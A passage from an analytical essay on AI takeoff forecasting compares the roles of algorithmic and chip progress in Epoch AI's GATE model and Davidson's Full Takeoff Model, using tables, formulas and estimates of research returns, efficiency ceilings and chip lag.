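| Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 230% |
| Catching up with existing models | 60-fold | 410% |

Catch-up rates are a poor guide to the automation date. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation, but developers had to train BERT first. Distillation makes an existing capability available to more companies without providing a way to train the first AI that can do every task, the event whose date GATE and the Full Takeoff Model estimate.

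With GATE's default exponents and no ceilings, Ho's interval of twofold to fiftyfold a year gives algorithmic gains of 1.8 to 3.8 OOMs over ten years. The interval for chips, 36% to 66% a year, gives gains of 1.3 to 2.1 OOMs. At 1 OOM a year, uncertainty about the current rate of progress therefore makes a difference of about two years for algorithms and nine months for chips, even though the chip interval is meant to be more inclusive.

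### How much of this progress comes from larger training runs?

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may result from more computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. The switch from LSTMs to transformers stood out because its benefit grew with the size of the training run.

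The team then extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of typical notable training runs in 2023. At that scale, algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM baseline. Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, very close to GATE's default. At 10^16 FLOP, however, the gain over a decade could be as little as twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives for hardware.

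The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the older design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers trained with ever more computation. Their algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't rise relative to slightly simpler transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. The 63% growth comes entirely from larger training runs. Since the computation in notable runs grew about fourfold a year, each extra order of magnitude of computation added roughly 0.35 orders of magnitude of apparent algorithmic progress.

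This affects GATE because GATE measures progress relative to the algorithms of early 2025, when developers were already using transformers. If much of the 70% comes from the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs, GATE counts a gain that its starting point already includes, and the true rate of future algorithmic progress is lower. Some of the progress now attributed to algorithms would also be due to cheaper chips, because they make the larger runs affordable.

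The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used less than 10^18 FLOP, so their conclusions about modern training runs depend on a very long extrapolation. They also didn't experiment with better training data, and they acknowledge that tuning large LSTMs more carefully might narrow the gap. Epoch AI points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before its article without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by an effect of scale. For example, according to Epoch AI's research list *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

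GATE's 70% is therefore a defensible starting rate, but the evidence is consistent with rates from close to that of chips to more than five times as high. At 48%, the contest's rate with fixed data, algorithms would be improving only slightly faster than chips did between 2023 and 2025.

### Why software matters when both start at the same speed

Faster initial progress in algorithms can't fully explain why they often matter more than hardware, because Davidson didn't assume it. Most measurements available in 2023 put the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at one to two years, but in the summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson followed Cotra and used two and a half years, the same as for chips. Davidson assumed that progress is slower for the algorithms needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Yet Davidson's ranking of what matters most for takeoff speed includes the returns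 to software research and omits the returns to hardware research.

Algorithmic progress often matters more partly because software research responds to the wake-up sooner than hardware research does. Software research grows almost as fast before the wake-up as after it, so its cumulative total is already growing at close to the later pace. Cumulative hardware research takes many years to catch up with its larger budgets, and a three-year takeoff ends before most of that response arrives. Chipmakers must also manufacture new designs before anyone can use them, while a company can use a new algorithm in its next training run.

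The returns to software research are also close to the level needed for AI-run research to keep accelerating progress by itself, so moderate changes in these returns can produce very different takeoffs. Hardware returns are well above that level throughout Davidson's range.

Software returns are also less certain than hardware returns. Published estimates go down to about 0.8, but Epoch AI argues that many are too low because they assume algorithms improve threefold a year when the true figure may be tenfold. It expects the correction to raise them several-fold. Since the returns are a ratio of growth rates, the direct effect is closer to a doubling, which would raise an estimate of 1.25 to about 2.6. The possible range is then about threefold, compared with less than twofold for hardware. If much of the faster progress comes from larger training runs, however, less of it is due to research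 and the estimated returns fall again.

### Is software more important because it is less certain?

Epoch AI's limits for φ seem to support this. The next table uses the closed-form solution again, with θ reset so that growth always starts at the default rate.

| | φ | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, lowest φ | 0.01 | 1.33 OOMs |
| Chips, default | 0.0769 | 1.21 OOMs |
| Chips, highest φ | 1 | 0.61 OOMs |
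| Algorithms, lowest φ | 0.1 | 2.64 OOMs |
| Algorithms, default | 0.32 | 1.77 OOMs |
| Algorithms, highest φ | 1 | 0.97 OOMs |

The gain varies by 0.72 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for chips and 1.67 for algorithms. At 1 OOM a year, that variation moves the automation date by about nine months for chips and 20 months for algorithms.

The range of φ is wider for chips, at a factor of 100, than for algorithms, at a factor of ten. But algorithms still produce the larger spread because φ acts on progress that researchers have already made, and algorithms improve more than chips in ten years. If algorithms started at Davidson's 28% a year instead of 70%, the same range of φ would give gains of 0.64 to 1.24 OOMs, a spread of 0.61, which is slightly less than the spread for chips. Most of the apparent effect of uncertainty in GATE therefore comes, again, from the fast initial rate of algorithmic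 progress.

### Better algorithms improve every chip

Better algorithms immediately increase what installed chips can do, but better chip designs take effect with a lag that depends on how quickly new chips come to make up most of the installed stock.

Suppose spending on chips grows at a rate i, the efficiency of new chips grows at a rate h, and a share δ of existing chips drops out each year. Chips bought some years ago are less efficient than new ones, but companies also bought fewer of them, and some have since failed. Adding up the purchases of all past years gives:

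average efficiency of installed chips ÷ efficiency of new chips = (i + δ) ÷ (i + δ + h)

The lag is the time new chips took to improve by that ratio:

lag = ln[(i + δ + h) ÷ (i + δ)] ÷ h

With GATE's values of 30% for δ and 27.5% for h, and Davidson's 22% for growth in chip spending, installed chips are on average 65% as efficient as new ones, a lag of about a year and a half. If spending doesn't grow, the lag is 2.4 years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the lag is only about one year.

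The lag between new and installed chips delays the effect of a change in chip efficiency, but it doesn't reduce the growth of computing power once growth is steady. Installed chips then improve at the same rate as new ones, only later, and today's chips already have a similar lag. If chip efficiency suddenly doubled while spending grew at 22% a year, total computing power would be about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been after one year, 1.8 times after two years and 1.9 times after three. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have its full effect on the first day.

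The delay also weakens the effect of assumptions about hardware research when automation is close. Raising hardware φ from the default to 0.2 lowers the efficiency of new chips by 0.16 OOMs after ten years. With a lag of a year and a half, it lowers the efficiency of installed chips by only about 0.12 OOMs over the same period.

A single large training run may have a shorter lag than the world's chips as a whole, since companies often fill a new data centre with new chips. But Epoch AI estimates that the largest centres, which use about a gigawatt of power, take about two years to build.

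### The cost of expanding quickly

The rising cost of rapid expansion is a second obstacle for hardware in GATE. If x is the computing power added in a year as a proportion of what already exists, the default settings of Epoch AI give:

cost relative to the list price = [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8x

| New computing power bought in a year, relative to the total | Cost relative to the list price |
|---|---|
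| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% (enough to replace the chips that drop out) | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 7 times |
| 120% | 14 times |

The formula measures new capacity in FLOP rather than in chips or factories. If chips become twice as efficient and the planner buys the same number, GATE counts the expansion as twice as large and charges more for each unit of computing power. Better algorithms don't trigger this extra charge. If the planner was adding 80% a year and keeps its total spending the same, doubling chip efficiency increases the computing power it adds in the first year by only 30%.

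This part of GATE seems to penalize hardware too heavily. The long construction times and scarce equipment that Epoch AI cites limit how many chips the industry can make, but better designs can be made in much the same factories. Recent experience doesn't fit the formula well either. For the world's computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, purchases have to equal about 120% of the existing total, and GATE puts the cost of buying that much at 14 times the list price. Yet buyers got more performance per dollar over this period. The extra cost might be in buildings and power supplies rather than chips, but it would have to be enormous.

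### What if algorithms are close to their limit?

GATE also limits how efficient algorithms can become. By default, they can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as they were at the start of 2025, and users can set this limit anywhere from 50 to 100 million times. Epoch AI calls the default highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it.

The first argument estimates the least computation that could train a program to recognize the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection. This estimate, about 10^11 FLOP, is 10 OOMs less than a leading system used. The calculation appears to be mistaken because it uses ImageNet's 1,000 categories where the underlying theorem refers to training examples, of which ImageNet has more than a million. Correcting this reduces the room for improvement to between 4 and 5 OOMs.

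Second, Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, 12 OOMs less than Davidson's training requirement. However, evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, so a machine trained from scratch might never get close to that figure. Third, Epoch AI notes that algorithms have improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014 and considers another 4 more likely than not. The default seems to rest mainly on this third argument, although the text of the *GATE* paper gives 100,000 where the table gives 10,000. The discrepancy changes the ten-year gain by only 0.05 OOMs.

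The next table adds the ceiling to GATE's software equation, using the same slowing term as for hardware.

| Software ceiling | Gain after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1.20 OOMs | 1.53 OOMs | 1.65 OOMs |
| 10,000 times | 1.51 OOMs | 2.20 OOMs | 2.67 OOMs |
| 100 million times | 1.64 OOMs | 2.47 OOMs | 3.08 OOMs |

With the default ceiling for chips, they gain 1.08 orders of magnitude after ten years, 1.98 after twenty and 2.73 after thirty. If algorithms can become only 50 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.7 orders of magnitude, chips contribute more within twenty years.

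A very high training requirement has a similar effect, because algorithms can supply at most 4 OOMs under the default ceiling. If full automation takes 10^39 FLOP, chips must provide at least 3.1 OOMs, after counting the same contributions from spending, training share and running time as in the earlier hardware calculation.

### When algorithmic research needs more computation

Testing new algorithms can take a great deal of computation, since a small experiment may give the wrong answer. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm with great promise at large scale might look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. If computing power stopped growing, researchers could miss such improvements as well as be unable to use them.

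GATE's software equation leaves out this need for experiments, which the Full Takeoff Model includes. Accounting for it makes hardware progress matter more. Suppose, for example, that half the growth in software research input comes from researchers and half from computation for experiments. With returns of 1.25, each extra OOM of chip efficiency would eventually bring 0.6 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency as well, so hardware progress would count 1.6 times as much as it does in the models' simple sum.

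Nobody knows how strong this limit is. Ho leans towards thinking it is strong, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research could produce roughly five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year. Better training data might also allow rapid progress without larger experiments. In an article listed on Epoch AI's page, Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that existing data can't settle the question and that researchers need to run experiments.

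GATE can't simulate the opposite extreme, in which algorithms improve rapidly without more hardware. Potlogea and Ho explain that several OOMs of algorithmic progress in a year would require the simulated economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. The low λ is a large part of the reason. For algorithms to start out improving by 2 OOMs a year instead of 0.3, the software research budget would have to be about 700,000 times as large, which is about 30 times today's world output. GATE therefore understates the importance of algorithms if AI researchers are cheap, plentiful and able to work with few experiments.

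### When budgets stop growing

High returns to research matter most when other sources of growth have slowed. If spending on research and chips has reached its cap and can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, Davidson's returns imply long-run growth of about 16% a year for chips and 4% for algorithms. Adding the 3% growth in spending on chips gives combined growth of about 22%, or 0.1 OOMs a year, with better chips providing 70% of it. A training run that is one OOM too small would then need about ten more years to reach the requirement, or more than thirty if chips stopped improving.

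A longer example, which uses GATE's default training requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, shows the effect of a low software ceiling and capped budgets. After allowing for longer running time, the largest run has to grow by 8.3 OOMs. As before, chip spending and the share of computation used for training provide 3.7 of these, so improvements in chips and algorithms must together provide the other 4.6. Research budgets grow by 17% a year for hardware and 25% for software until each reaches 1% of today's world output, and then stay constant. The example leaves out the chip lag, economic growth and any help from AI in research. The next table gives the number of years from the start of 2025 until the run is large enough.

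| | Algorithms can improve 10,000-fold | Algorithms can improve 50-fold |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's other defaults | 24 years | 38 years |
| Algorithms start at 230% a year instead of 70% | 17 years | 37 years |
| Chips start at 40% a year instead of 27.5% | 20 years | 28 years |
| Hardware ceiling of 10^21 instead of 10^23 | 28 years | 93 years |

In the first column, faster algorithms bring the automation date forward by seven years and faster chips by about four. In the second, algorithms get close to their limit long before the automation date, so even reaching that limit instantly would bring the date forward by only about six months. Chips must supply the remaining 2.9 orders of magnitude. Automation arrives ten years earlier if chip progress starts at its recent pace, but more than half a century later if the ceiling is only 3 orders of magnitude above today's chips, because progress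 becomes extremely slow just before the limit.

Help from AI would shorten all these times, and would probably shorten the longest ones a great deal. The 50-fold limit is the least likely assumption in the example. If Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is right, algorithms had already improved more than 50-fold between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026, so the whole second column is impossible. At the 1.6-fold rate of the small-model contest, they would not pass the 50-fold limit until 2033.
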